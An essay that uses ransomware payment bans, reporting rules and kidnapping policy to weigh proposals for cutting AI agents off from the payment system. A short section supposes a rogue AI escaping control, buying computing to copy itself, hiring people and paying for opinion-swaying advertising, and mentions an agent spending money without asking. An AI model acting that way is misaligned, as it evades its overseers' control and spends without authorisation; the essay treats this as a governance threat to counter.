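# Ransom payment bans and payment reporting as models for cutting off payments to AI agents

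## Ransom payments, agent payments and the proposal to cut them off

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to demand money for restoring a victim's systems or keeping stolen data private, though the term sometimes covers data theft alone. A ransom payment is money or anything else of value that the victim, or someone acting for the victim, gives to the extorter. Ransomware criminals took more than $1 billion from victims worldwide in 2023, according to industry estimates in *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), a consultation paper from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

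Governments have argued for years over whether to ban ransom payments or only require victims to report them. More recently, some writers on AI governance have suggested using the payment system to control AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, including buying and selling. Some agents may have no one who is visibly responsible for them. A payment cut-off is any rule that aims to stop money from reaching such agents or coming from them. The debate over ransoms gives some idea of how well such a rule would work, provided the two kinds of payment are alike in the ways that matter.

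### One ransom, from intrusion to cash-out

In the autumn of 2019, hackers got past a Canadian insurance company's firewall and installed BitPaymer, a program that encrypted all the company's computer systems. Unusually, much of what followed is public, because the English insurer that paid the ransom went to court to get it back. *AA v Persons Unknown* (2020) is the High Court of Justice's official summary of the ruling.

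The hackers left a note with an email address, warning that no free decryption software existed and that disclosure could make decryption impossible, according to a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland writing for the legal news site Conventus Law (2020). The Canadian company turned to its insurer, the first intermediary (any firm that helps a payment happen) in the chain. Cyber policies often cover ransoms along with legal and public relations costs, according to Data Protection Report's *Adventures in cyber litigation* (2020). The insurer then appointed an incident response company to negotiate. That company brought the demand down from $1.2 million to $950,000, according to The Register's *Canadian insurer paid for ransomware decryptor. Now it's hunting the scum down* (2020).

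The insurer drew money from an English bank account, and an agent who handled such purchases used it to buy 109.25 bitcoin and sent them to the address the hackers had supplied. The hackers then handed over a decryption tool, which staff had to run on every machine. This took five days for 20 servers and another ten business days for 1,000 desktop computers.

Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, then tracked the bitcoin. The recipients had converted some of it into ordinary currency, but 96 coins had gone to an address linked to Bitfinex, a cryptocurrency exchange. Exchanges keep records of their customers' identities under anti-money-laundering rules. The judge froze the 96 coins and ordered Bitfinex to disclose who held them. Bitfinex later told The Register that it had helped with the tracing and that the insurer's attention had moved elsewhere.

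Most ransoms take a similar route. A working group of insurers, banks, investigators and officials walked through a typical attack for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Information Sharing in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (2024). The attack took about a week from intrusion to payment and included two steps that do not appear in the published accounts of the Canadian case: the victim or its representative usually checks that the gang is not under US sanctions before paying, and the victim often sends a small test payment ahead of the full sum. The group also reported that most victims do not tell their bank what the money is for, because they fear liability and bad publicity. It based this on members' experience, not on a count of cases. US guidance tells banks to report ransom payments they become aware of, but a bank may have no reason to suspect one. This matters for any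 rule that relies on banks, because the firm best placed to stop a payment may know the least about it.

Ransomware criminals usually have to share the ransom. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy describe operators who develop ransomware and lease it to affiliates, who break into networks and normally keep most of each ransom. They cite an 80/20 split at LockBit, once the most prolific such group. Starting from a single cluster of Bitcoin addresses, which they think a ransom negotiator ran, they traced 465 likely ransom addresses that had received $401 million between August 2019 and December 2022. If they are right about the cluster, one firm handled hundreds of ransoms, and a rule binding that firm would have covered all of them.

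### Paying for a key and paying for silence

The Canadian company's insurer bought a tool, and within days the company could see that it worked. Other victims pay to keep stolen data private, but they can never check whether it stays private.

*U.S. Government Agency Paid $1M to Data Extortion Group Kairos* (Paganini, 2026) recounts one such case from a leaked negotiation transcript that the anti-ransomware organisation Ransom-ISAC analysed. Kairos claimed to have taken 1.6 million files from a small American county, apparently Union County in Ohio, and opened at $3 million. The county offered $100,000 and gradually raised its offer to $430,000. Kairos then threatened to publish the files unless it received $1 million by Friday, and the county paid on 13 June 2025. In return, it got a text file listing file names as "proof of deletion". Anyone still holding a copy of the data could have produced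 the same list, and Kairos gave the county no independent way to check, as SecurityWeek's *County Government Reportedly Paid $1 Million to Cyber Extortion Group* also noted. The bitcoin was split between two wallets and then moved towards the exchanges ByBit and OKX and the Russian exchange BELQI.

Ransomware groups' promises to delete stolen data have a poor record. When police took over LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found data that the group had promised to delete for victims who paid. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the American company Change Healthcare reportedly paid $22 million that year, and the hacker who claimed to have provided access then said he still had the data. ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack* reported that a second group then demanded money over files from the same company.

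Victims seem to pay more readily for something they can test. Coveware, which helps companies respond to extortion, reported in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that 15% of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when criminals had only stolen data, a record low for the firm. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when criminals had encrypted their data. The first figure comes from Coveware's own cases and the second from a survey, so the gap between them is only a rough guide.

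The Home Office's definition of ransomware covers both kinds of demand, so a ban built on it would too. But the consequences of obeying the ban would differ greatly. A hospital that cannot pay for a decryption key may stay shut for longer, while a county that cannot pay for silence gives up a promise that may be worth little. Payments to AI agents differ from both because the payer is typically a willing customer who expects to get what they paid for.

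### AI agents that spend and earn

Agents differ from other software in degree. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, takes four marks of agency from earlier research: the system pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, affects the world with no human in between, behaves as though built for an objective, and plans over long periods. Such systems already spend money. Denton mentions a journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking first, and notes that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal have announced plans to build payments into agents' work. Agents can also earn money by selling goods or services.

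An agent usually has a principal, the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. In the egg purchase, the principal was the journalist. An AI agent is unidentified if the counterparty, the other side of the deal, cannot establish a responsible principal. Many such agents may belong to ordinary people who never thought to label them.

The more serious worry is rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. It would need money mainly for computing, because AI models run on expensive chips that somebody has to buy or rent. Denton says such a system could, for example, buy computing power to copy itself, hire people for tasks it cannot do, or pay for advertising to sway opinion.

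Denton uses this to argue for controlling agents through the financial system. A few banks, card networks and exchanges handle most payments, and they can already see and block transactions, as they do to enforce sanctions. Cutting off an agent's access could therefore work as a "kill switch". Denton also lists milder tools, including registering the wallets that agents control, capping agents' spending and flagging unusual transactions. Denton concedes that agents could use cryptocurrency to get around the banks, but argues that they would still need an exchange to convert it into ordinary money.

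Denton argues that an AI system without financial access cannot act on a meaningful scale, "at least within today's global economic system". This is a conjecture, and it depends heavily on that qualification. These proposals would fall mainly on payment firms, while a stricter rule would bind everyone who deals with an agent, including customers and shopkeepers.

### From advice to a general ban

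Rules on ransom payments range from a nonbinding recommendation to a ban without exceptions. They differ most in who decides whether a ransom is paid.

| Rule | What it means | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not to pay | Officials recommend against paying, and the victim remains free to pay. | The victim |
| Payment reporting | The victim must tell the authorities about a payment after making it. | The victim |
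| Prior notification | The victim must tell the authorities before paying, so that they can advise or block. | The victim, unless the authorities step in |
| Licence | The victim may pay only with official permission. | The authorities, case by case |
| Targeted ban | The law forbids some payers, such as public bodies and infrastructure operators, to pay at all. | The law for those payers, the victim elsewhere |
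| General ban | The law forbids every victim to pay, whatever the reasons. | The law |

Britain started with advice from its National Crime Agency and National Cyber Security Centre, which have long told victims not to pay. The British government later consulted on requiring victims to disclose that they intended to pay, according to Pinsent Masons' *Laws to disrupt ransomware payments considered in the UK*. Under that proposal, victims would get advice before deciding how to respond, according to CIR Magazine's *Consultation on proposals to tackle ransomware*. In December 2026, the government announced a targeted ban and a requirement that larger firms report attacks, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026).

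The steps overlap. Prior notification is close to a licence if officials can refuse the payment, and a ban with waivers is close to one too. Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) co-chair the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group that the Institute for Security and Technology convenes. In their memo *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, they doubt that many victims would apply for a waiver, since people who pay a ransom generally want the trouble over quickly and quietly. They also describe how a government could move along the scale over time, banning payments by public bodies first and by private firms later.

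Each of these rules has a counterpart for AI agents. A government could advise people against dealing with unidentified agents, make payment firms report such dealings, require a licence for them, or ban some or all firms from them.

### What the comparison has to settle

If a law forbade people and firms to pay or take money from AI agents that have no identifiable principal, would it meet the same resistance as a ban on ransom payments? Would it keep money from reaching those agents?

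A ransomware victim knows that the payee is a criminal because the payee has demanded a ransom. The victim seldom knows which criminal, and the English insurer had to sue "persons unknown". But nobody pays a ransom by mistake, so a ban can simply forbid the payment. Someone who buys a translation online, or rents out server time, may not know that the other party is a machine. A payment cut-off would have to require that person to find out first, or else punish only those who knew. Requiring everyone to check would burden a great many honest transactions, while punishing only those who knew would give people a reason not to ask.

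A cut-off could stop payments to agents or payments from them. Ransom rules deal with money going to the extorter. The equivalent rule here would stop payments to agents, which would bind their customers and deprive the agents of income. Stopping payments from agents would bind their suppliers, including the companies that rent out computing, and would make the money agents hold useless. Only a rule on spending would affect an agent that had stolen its funds.

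Debates about ransom bans often confuse whether people would resist a rule with whether it would work. A rule could provoke fierce opposition and still work. A government can also adopt a ban and see no obvious benefit. Some governments have forbidden their own agencies to pay ransoms, and Daniel and colleagues found no clear fall in attacks on those agencies.

Success also means something slightly different in the two cases. The Home Office wants less money to reach ransomware gangs so that they will stop attacking British organisations. This is deterrence, which reduces harmful acts by making them unprofitable for those who choose them. A cut-off aimed at rogue AI would depend more on resource denial, which means taking away the money or equipment that the harmful acts require. Deterrence can succeed even if the gangs stay rich, as long as they expect no money from the next victim, whereas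 resource denial fails if the AI system can get its computing some other way.

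## The argument for banning ransom payments, premise by premise

The main argument for a ban is that paying a ransom can be the best choice for one victim but harm victims in general. In 2023, ransomware hit two large casino companies within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. Victims still bring up the comparison to Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, according to Veeam, Coveware's parent company. Two cases cannot show that paying caused the difference, but an executive whose computers are down would understandably find them persuasive.

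Paying a ransom mostly harms people other than the payer. Each ransom helps finance the next attack and gives criminals a reason to carry it out. If every victim refused, attacks would bring in no ransoms and the gangs would presumably turn to other ways of making money. But no victim can count on the others to refuse, and a victim who refuses alone bears the whole loss and gets almost none of the benefit. This is a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. Supporters of a ban want the law to require every victim to refuse.

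Their argument depends on four premises:

1. Attackers attack for profit.
2. A ban lowers the share of victims who pay by enough to make attacks unprofitable.
3. Attackers notice and do not simply move to other victims or methods.
4. The attacks that a ban prevents would have done more harm than the ban does to victims who may not pay.

A ban on ransom payments can only deter attackers who respond sensibly to a fall in income. Few people dispute that ransomware gangs want money, but lone attackers and very small groups made up 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, and some of them also want notoriety or have political aims, according to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). Gangs that want money can also be bad at getting it. LockBit would probably have earned more in the long run by deleting stolen data when victims paid, but it kept the data.

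### The attacker's sum

A simple formula gives the profit that an attacker can expect from one attack:

profit = p × R − c

Here p is the chance that the victim pays, R is the ransom and c is the attacker's cost per attack. Suppose that 25% of victims pay, the ransom is $400,000 and an attack costs $20,000. The attacker can expect an average of $100,000 in ransom and $80,000 in profit per attack. Attacks lose money on average only when p × R is less than c, which here means fewer than 5% of victims pay.

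The $20,000 is invented, but the other two numbers are realistic. In the third quarter of 2026, just over 20% of Coveware's clients paid, and the median payment was $400,000, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

The formula also illustrates the collective action problem. Ransomware gangs now name about 11,000 victims a year. If one more of those victims refused to pay, p would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the expected profit from each attack would fall by about $36, too little for any attacker to notice.

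Suppose a targeted ban covers 20% of victims, who all obey it and would otherwise have paid as often as everyone else. The ban's effect then depends on whether attackers can tell which victims it covers.

| Situation | Share of attacked victims who pay | Expected profit per attack |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 25% | $80,000 |
| Ban covers 20% of victims, and attackers cannot tell which | 20% | $60,000 |
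| Ban covers 20% of victims, and attackers avoid them | 25% | $80,000 |
| Ban covers 80% of victims, and attackers cannot tell which | 5% | $0 |

If attackers can tell which victims a ban covers, they will switch to those still allowed to pay. The covered organisations become safer, but the others may face more attacks. If attackers cannot tell, everyone gets a little protection, but attacks remain very profitable until the ban covers about four victims in five. This gives governments a reason to hide which firms a targeted ban covers, and that reason applies to Britain's list of infrastructure operators.

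The same arithmetic applies to a general ban that some victims break. With these numbers, attacks remain profitable unless at least four out of five victims who would otherwise have paid obey the ban.

The 5% threshold depends heavily on the size of the ransom. An attacker's income depends on the average payment, which a few huge ransoms can pull far above the median. Coveware's average in the third quarter of 2026 was $1,025,278, and at that average attacks stay profitable until fewer than 2% of victims pay. Most ransoms are much smaller. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) reports a median payment of $59,556 in 2025. If an attack still cost $20,000, a ransom of that size would be worth pursuing only if at least a third of victims paid. Attacks on small firms probably cost less than that, but a ban could still make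 small ransoms unprofitable while large ones remained worth pursuing.

An attacker's costs matter just as much, and some of them are falling. Many gangs buy their way in through an access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells entry to others. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures the firm Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Access is only one expense, but if all the others fell by the same proportion, the $20,000 attack would now cost about $6,200, and the threshold would drop from 5% to about 1.5%.

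Criminals may give up ransomware while it still makes money if something else makes more, which helps the case for a ban. An attacker who could earn $30,000 from fraud with the same effort would switch once fewer than 12.5% of victims paid. Potential victims gain from the switch only if the fraud does less damage than the ransomware did.

### Payment rates have fallen without a general ban

The share of victims who pay has fallen substantially in recent years, mostly for reasons other than law. This decline partly tests the argument because it shows how attackers behave when p drops.

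Veeam has published yearly averages for Coveware's cases, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates since 2022.

| Year | Share who paid, Coveware's cases | Share who paid, Chainalysis's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | |
| 2020 | 70% | |
| 2021 | 49% | |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% |
| 2024 | 30% | 64% |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% |

Coveware's rate reached a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and rose slightly in the third, which Coveware attributed to normal variation.

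The two firms' figures move in the same direction but differ widely in level. Coveware counts only its own clients, who have hired professional help, and Veeam warns that they are not a representative sample. Chainalysis covers the whole industry, but nobody knows the total number of victims. The sudden drop it reports for 2025 may shrink as it identifies more payments from that year.

Chainalysis attributes the decline in payments to better responses by victims, closer attention from regulators and police action against the gangs. According to Coveware, companies have also learned that paying for silence does not free them from notifying regulators or make lawsuits much less likely. None of this required a general ban. The victims who stopped paying were probably those who found it easiest to stop, so a ban would have to work on the rest, including victims with no usable backups.

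Ransomware revenue has not fallen as much as the payment rate. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, 8% less than its current figure of $892 million for 2024. But these totals grow as analysts link more addresses to gangs. Chainalysis's first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, as The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* noted, and the 2025 total may reach $900 million. If we compare the first estimates for each year, revenue did not fall. Victims who still paid tended to pay more, with the median payment rising from $12,738 to $59,556.

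Attackers care about p × R, the expected income from an attack, and the evidence on it is mixed. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports on the negotiations that the security firm GuidePoint handled in the third quarter of 2026. The share of clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, so expected income per attack fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. However, GuidePoint handled only 29 cases that quarter, so only about six clients paid.

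In Coveware's cases, by contrast, the average amount paid per attack rose even as the share of victims who paid fell slightly. In the last quarter of 2025, 20% of victims paid an average of $591,988, or about $118,000 per attack. In the second quarter of 2026, only 19% paid, the lowest rate Coveware has recorded, but the average payment was $1.9 million, or about $360,000 per attack. A few very large payments caused the increase, many of them by law firms that wanted to protect their clients' secrets.

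Meanwhile, the number of known victims kept rising. Three firms counted the victims that gangs named in the third quarter of 2026, and all three arrived at high totals:

- Check Point counted 2,830, and also found more active gangs, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*.
- GuidePoint counted 2,760, a record, according to Hinton.
- Comparitech counted 2,627, also a record, according to Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*.

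These figures count claims rather than attacks. Most come from leak sites, the websites where gangs name victims and publish stolen files. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites. The lists can also grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same, because gangs use leak sites mainly to pressure victims who have not paid.

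The size of this effect depends on which estimate of the payment rate is right. The number of victims claimed on leak sites rose by 50% in 2025. If gangs listed only victims who refused to pay, the drop Coveware reports in the payment rate, from 30% to 24%, would lengthen the lists by about 9%, a small part of the rise. The drop Chainalysis reports, from 64% to 29%, would almost double them, which is more than the full 50% rise. We therefore cannot tell from leak sites alone how much attacks increased.

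Still, there is no sign of the large fall in attacks that supporters of a ban hope for. This does not refute their argument, because a payment rate of 20% or 25% is far above the 5% in the example, and the formula predicts that attackers will carry on at that rate. Attacks might also have risen faster if victims had kept paying as they did in 2019. But a government that bans payments to reduce attacks should not expect a moderate fall in payments to be enough.

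### How attackers respond when victims stop paying

The extortion campaigns of the gang CL0P come closest to a test of what happens when very few victims pay. CL0P buys a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, and uses it to steal data from many of the software's customers at once. It then tries to extort each customer separately. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) follows five of these campaigns, each named after the software that CL0P exploited.

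In the Accellion campaign of 2021, the gang hit more than 100 organisations, and Coveware estimates that nearly 25% paid. The GoAnywhere campaign of March 2023 hit 100 to 150 organisations, and about 20% paid. A few months later, the MOVEit campaign hit 2,000 to 3,000 organisations, and only about 2.5% paid. The Cleo campaign of 2024 hit several hundred organisations, and Coveware recorded no payments. These estimates rest on cases that Coveware handled, so other victims may have paid without its knowledge.

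The payment rate fell by 90% between Accellion and MOVEit, but the number of payers probably rose, from 25 (a quarter of 100 organisations) to between 50 and 75 (2.5% of 2,000 to 3,000). Scale also made each attack cheap. The Accellion flaw reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, or a few thousand dollars per victim at most. A gang that can spread one purchase over thousands of victims can make money at payment rates far below 5%, so a ban would stop it only if almost every victim complied.

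After Cleo, CL0P ran the same kind of campaign in 2025, stealing data through a flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite, a widely used business program. Very few victims paid that time either. The gang may not have learned from Cleo, or it may have reasoned that Oracle customers were better targets because their data was more sensitive and they often could not tell what had been taken. Either way, one campaign with almost no payments did not deter CL0P, so a ban might have to hold for years before gangs believed in it.

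When ransom money gets scarcer, attackers usually adapt before they quit. Corsin Camichel, who runs the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs were moving from large companies to small and medium ones, assuming that smaller victims pay faster. Arete said that some gangs had become more aggressive in negotiations and had begun contacting victims' employees and customers. Others study the stolen files to make more specific threats. The Silent Ransom Group chose law firms, for which exposure is especially damaging, and its members have posed as IT staff to get into offices.

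Gangs may also change what they demand money for. In February 2026, Coveware expected them to return to encrypting data, because victims are more likely to pay when their systems are down. By October it was reporting a "decisive shift" towards pure data theft, though it still predicted that some groups would go back to simpler disruption. A return to disruption is therefore still mostly a forecast. It would be a bad outcome, because a gang that shuts down a hospital does more immediate damage than one that copies the hospital's files.

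Payments to access brokers could give an early sign of whether a ban was working. Chainalysis found that ransom payments and leak-site postings tended to rise in the 30 days after brokers received unusually large sums. If a ban convinced attackers that they would make less money, they should buy less access, and payments to brokers should fall before attacks do. Brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, about the same as the year before. However, brokers also sell to other criminals, and many attackers get in without them.

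### Two American states with bans on public bodies

North Carolina and Florida have banned their public bodies from paying ransoms since 2022. StateScoop's *Time will tell if states' ransomware payment bans curb threat* asked that summer whether the bans would work, and there is still no good answer. A North Carolina official told The Record that the state believed its law would discourage criminals from seeking payment from its public bodies, but that belief is not evidence that it did.

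There appear to be no controlled studies of either ban and no published counts of attacks on public bodies before and after it took effect. Little is therefore known beyond Daniel and colleagues' observation that attacks on agencies under such bans have not clearly fallen.

A proper study would compare public bodies in these two states with similar bodies elsewhere, before and after 2022, and measure payments as well as attacks. If towns in Florida kept paying in secret, a steady number of attacks would show that the ban had failed to stop victims from paying, but would provide little evidence of how attackers respond when victims do stop.

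Even a good study of these bans might find no effect, for reasons that would not apply to a broader ban. Public bodies in two states are a tiny share of the world's ransomware victims, so banning them from paying would hardly change attackers' overall income. Chainalysis describes attackers as opportunists who go after whatever exposed systems they find, and many may never have heard of a state law in North Carolina. Those attackers would have no reason to avoid these towns. The bans could reduce attacks on the towns only if gangs knew about them and checked their targets first, and those gangs could easily attack someone else instead.

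### What kidnapping shows

Governments have much longer experience with ransoms for people. The United States and Britain have policies against making concessions to terrorists who take hostages, while several European governments have paid. Researchers have compared these countries to see whether refusal deters kidnappers, and have reached different conclusions.

The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016). The paper sorts countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. It then applies a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events and estimates when their average rate changed and by how much. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013,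 the increase was 26% to 57%.

Sandler summarized the result in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), saying that a government that gives in to get one hostage back can expect terrorists to take roughly one more. This is the same collective action problem, since the concession that frees one hostage is likely to harm another.

Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, is much more sceptical. Jenkins has studied hostage-taking since 1972 for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and has also advised on ransom negotiations. RAND's early research found little correlation between how governments negotiated and whether more kidnappings followed. Jenkins argues that a refusal to pay may not deter kidnappers because they may not know about the policy, may not believe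 it, or may want something other than money. Even when rescuers freed hostages, terrorists elsewhere assumed that the rescue story covered up a secret payment. Catching the kidnappers and destroying their groups seemed to reduce kidnappings most.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens kidnapped. It drew on a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken hostage since 2001. Americans were the largest group, at 225, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 Britons. The report attributed kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

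The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. New America compared national totals, which depend heavily on how many citizens a country has in dangerous places and how much terrorists want to hurt it. Americans could top the list and still be safer than they would have been under a policy of paying. Sandler thinks Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, but that concessions would make the threat worse. Brandt and colleagues looked for changes in the rate of kidnapping over time, which is a better way to test for deterrence. But they could not assign policies to countries at random. If citizens of countries that paid were also more exposed to the wars of those years, the estimated effect of concessions could include kidnappings that had other causes.

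The researchers also counted different sets of kidnappings. Brandt and colleagues studied politically motivated kidnappings up to 2013, and their data included 84 American victims since 2001. New America's total of 225 covers a few more years and includes victims of pirates.

Kidnappers' aims also changed. In the cases RAND studied in the 1970s, kidnappers often demanded that a government, frequently not the hostage's own, release prisoners. Refusing to pay money would do little to deter them. Brandt and colleagues might have found a bigger effect after 2001 because cash ransoms had become more important to kidnappers, though closer adherence by Britain and the United States to their no-concessions policies could also have contributed.

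Ransomware gangs should be easier to deter than terrorists in one respect, because most of them gain little from publicity without payment. But they should be harder to deter in other ways. A kidnapper has to guard and feed a hostage for months and risks being shot in a rescue, while a ransomware gang can attack hundreds of organisations from a country whose police leave it alone. The gang's costs are lower, so it can tolerate more refusals. Arrests, which Jenkins thinks matter most, are also harder to make.

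The American policy was also much weaker than a ban on payments because it bound only the government. As Jenkins points out, it was never meant to stop families or companies from paying. Kidnappers could reasonably expect money from an American hostage's employer even if they expected none from the government. So we can learn less from the policy's uncertain record about a law that would bind every victim.

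Italy came closer to such a law. In 1991, after decades of kidnappings for ransom by criminal gangs, it required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim's close family, to make payment impossible even if the relatives wanted to pay. Negotiations still took place. Kidnappers took the Sardinian businesswoman Silvia Melis in February 1997 and held her for 265 days. Talks that July led to a planned meeting to hand over the ransom, but the meeting did not take place.

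Kidnapping for ransom became rare in Italy, and the Sardinian gangs that specialised in it had largely disappeared by the end of the 1990s. The freeze may have helped, but the timing does not show how much, because kidnappings had already fallen well below their late-1970s peak when it became law, and the police were pursuing the gangs throughout. The freeze also gave families a strong reason not to call the police, who needed the families' help to catch the kidnappers.

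### Weighing prevented attacks against harm to victims

Even a ban that reduces attacks may do more harm than good. Let H be the average harm from an attack, and E the extra harm to a victim who would have paid but now cannot. If a ban reduces the number of attacks by a fraction r, and everyone obeys it, it does more good than harm when

r × H > (1 − r) × p × E

The left side is the harm from attacks the ban prevents, and the right side is the extra harm to victims of the remaining attacks who would otherwise have paid. Suppose again that 25% of victims would pay. If losing the option to pay doubles the harm to such a victim, so that E equals H, the ban has to prevent more than 20% of attacks. If the extra harm is four times H, the ban has to prevent more than half.

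E may be very large for a hospital that cannot restore its systems and close to zero for a victim who would only have paid for silence. A ban on payments for silence could therefore be worthwhile even if it prevented very few attacks, while a ban on payments for decryption keys would have to prevent many more. But many gangs demand money for both, so a law that treated the two kinds of payment differently would be hard to apply.

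The harm from attacks is large compared with the ransoms. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. A ban would save a great deal if it prevented even a few attacks this large, but it would also be very expensive if it prolonged one shutdown like Jaguar Land Rover's.

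A government also has to decide whether to count harm in other countries. If a British ban leads gangs to attack French targets instead, it prevents attacks in Britain but doesn't reduce the worldwide total. This choice greatly affects r, though it has little effect on whether voters at home like the policy.

Hostage cases show how severely refusing to pay can harm individual victims. New America found that 81% of hostages from European Union countries other than Britain held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. The groups may have had other reasons to kill Americans and Britons, so refusal to pay probably does not explain the whole gap. But in Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held, while all four of its American hostages there died.

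The harm also tends to come before the benefit. France began making fewer payments and attempting more rescues in 2010, and 12 of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after that change. Similarly, under a ransomware ban, the first victims would suffer the full harm of not paying while gangs were still finding out whether the government would enforce the law. The government would face pressure to make exceptions for those victims, and if it did, gangs would learn that a desperate enough victim could still pay.

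## The United Kingdom's ban on some victims only

Britain plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Everyone else could still pay. The ban would cover hospitals, and it could hurt them more than most other victims. The government hopes gangs will leave hospitals alone once they know hospitals cannot pay.

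These measures are not yet law. The Cabinet Office announced the plan on 3 December 2026 and promised more in a National Cyber Action Plan, which had not appeared by 5 December. The measures need an Act of Parliament, according to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), and the government intends to put them in a National Security Bill.

### What the Home Office proposed in January 2025

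From 14 January to 8 April 2025, the Home Office consulted the public on three proposals. The first was to ban ransom payments by the whole public sector, including local councils, and by regulated owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Central government departments already had a rule against paying. Britain counts 13 sectors as critical, including energy, water, health, food, finance and communications.

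The Home Office also asked whether the ban should cover these organisations' essential suppliers. In June 2024, criminals attacked a pathology service that was a joint venture between the NHS and private partners, forcing two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. If suppliers like this are still allowed to pay ransoms, gangs can make money by disrupting hospitals.

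The second proposal was a "payment prevention regime", which would require every victim outside the ban to notify officials before paying. Officials would review each planned payment and talk to the victim about ways to avoid it. They could block the payment if, for example, it might go to a sanctioned gang or break terrorist financing law. Otherwise the victim would decide whether to pay. According to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026), officials had earlier favoured a stricter system in which victims needed a licence to pay.

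The third proposal was a duty to report attacks, whether or not the victim paid. Within 72 hours, the victim would have to say whether the attackers had demanded a ransom, whether it could recover without help and, if possible, which gang was responsible. Within 28 days, it would have to send a fuller report, including how the attackers got in. The Home Office left open whether this duty would cover everyone or only victims above some threshold.

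The Home Office wanted these reports because police and intelligence agencies see only some of the attacks. Its research found that some victims do not report out of embarrassment, while others do not want to burden the police or think they should report only if they need help. Victims who recover quickly from backups are the least likely to report, although they could best show other organisations how to avoid paying.

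### Who supported each proposal

The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (July 2025) reports that most respondents backed the ban and mandatory reporting, but respondents were divided on prior notification.

| Proposal | All respondents in favour | Individuals in favour | Organisations in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ban | 72% | 81% | 65% |
| Prior notification by everyone outside the ban | 47% | 64% | 36% |
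| Reporting of attacks by every victim | 63% | 73% | 55% |

Organisations liked all three proposals less than individuals did, and the gap was widest for prior notification, which would have bound every private firm.

Respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure, who would be subject to the ban, were more likely to support it than the rest (82% compared with 69%). They were also more likely to think it would deter attacks on them (79% compared with 54%). They may have supported the ban because they expected it to protect them, or because many had never intended to pay.

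These percentages come from 233 individuals and organisations who chose to answer a survey, so they do not represent the country. They also exclude 40 other submissions, many from financial, insurance and membership bodies, so the percentages barely reflect insurers' opinions.

The wider public also disapproves of ransom payments in principle. In a 2024 Home Office poll, 68% said it was wrong for a business to pay because the money could fund more crime. People were less sure when asked about particular kinds of business or reasons for paying. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026), 52% of businesses have a rule or policy against paying, though they may not follow it once they are attacked.

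Much of the doubt about prior notification was practical. Respondents asked how long officials would take to decide, which matters a great deal to a company that cannot trade while it waits. Some doubted that the government had enough staff to review payments from the whole economy.

Narrower versions of the scheme, which exempted individuals or victims below a threshold, were even less popular. One organisation warned that gangs would keep their demands below any threshold and attack more often to make up the money. Others thought gangs would extort company executives personally if the rules exempted individuals. The Home Office concluded that respondents disagreed more about how to design the scheme than about whether to have one. That reading is generous, since only 36% of organisations supported even the most popular version.

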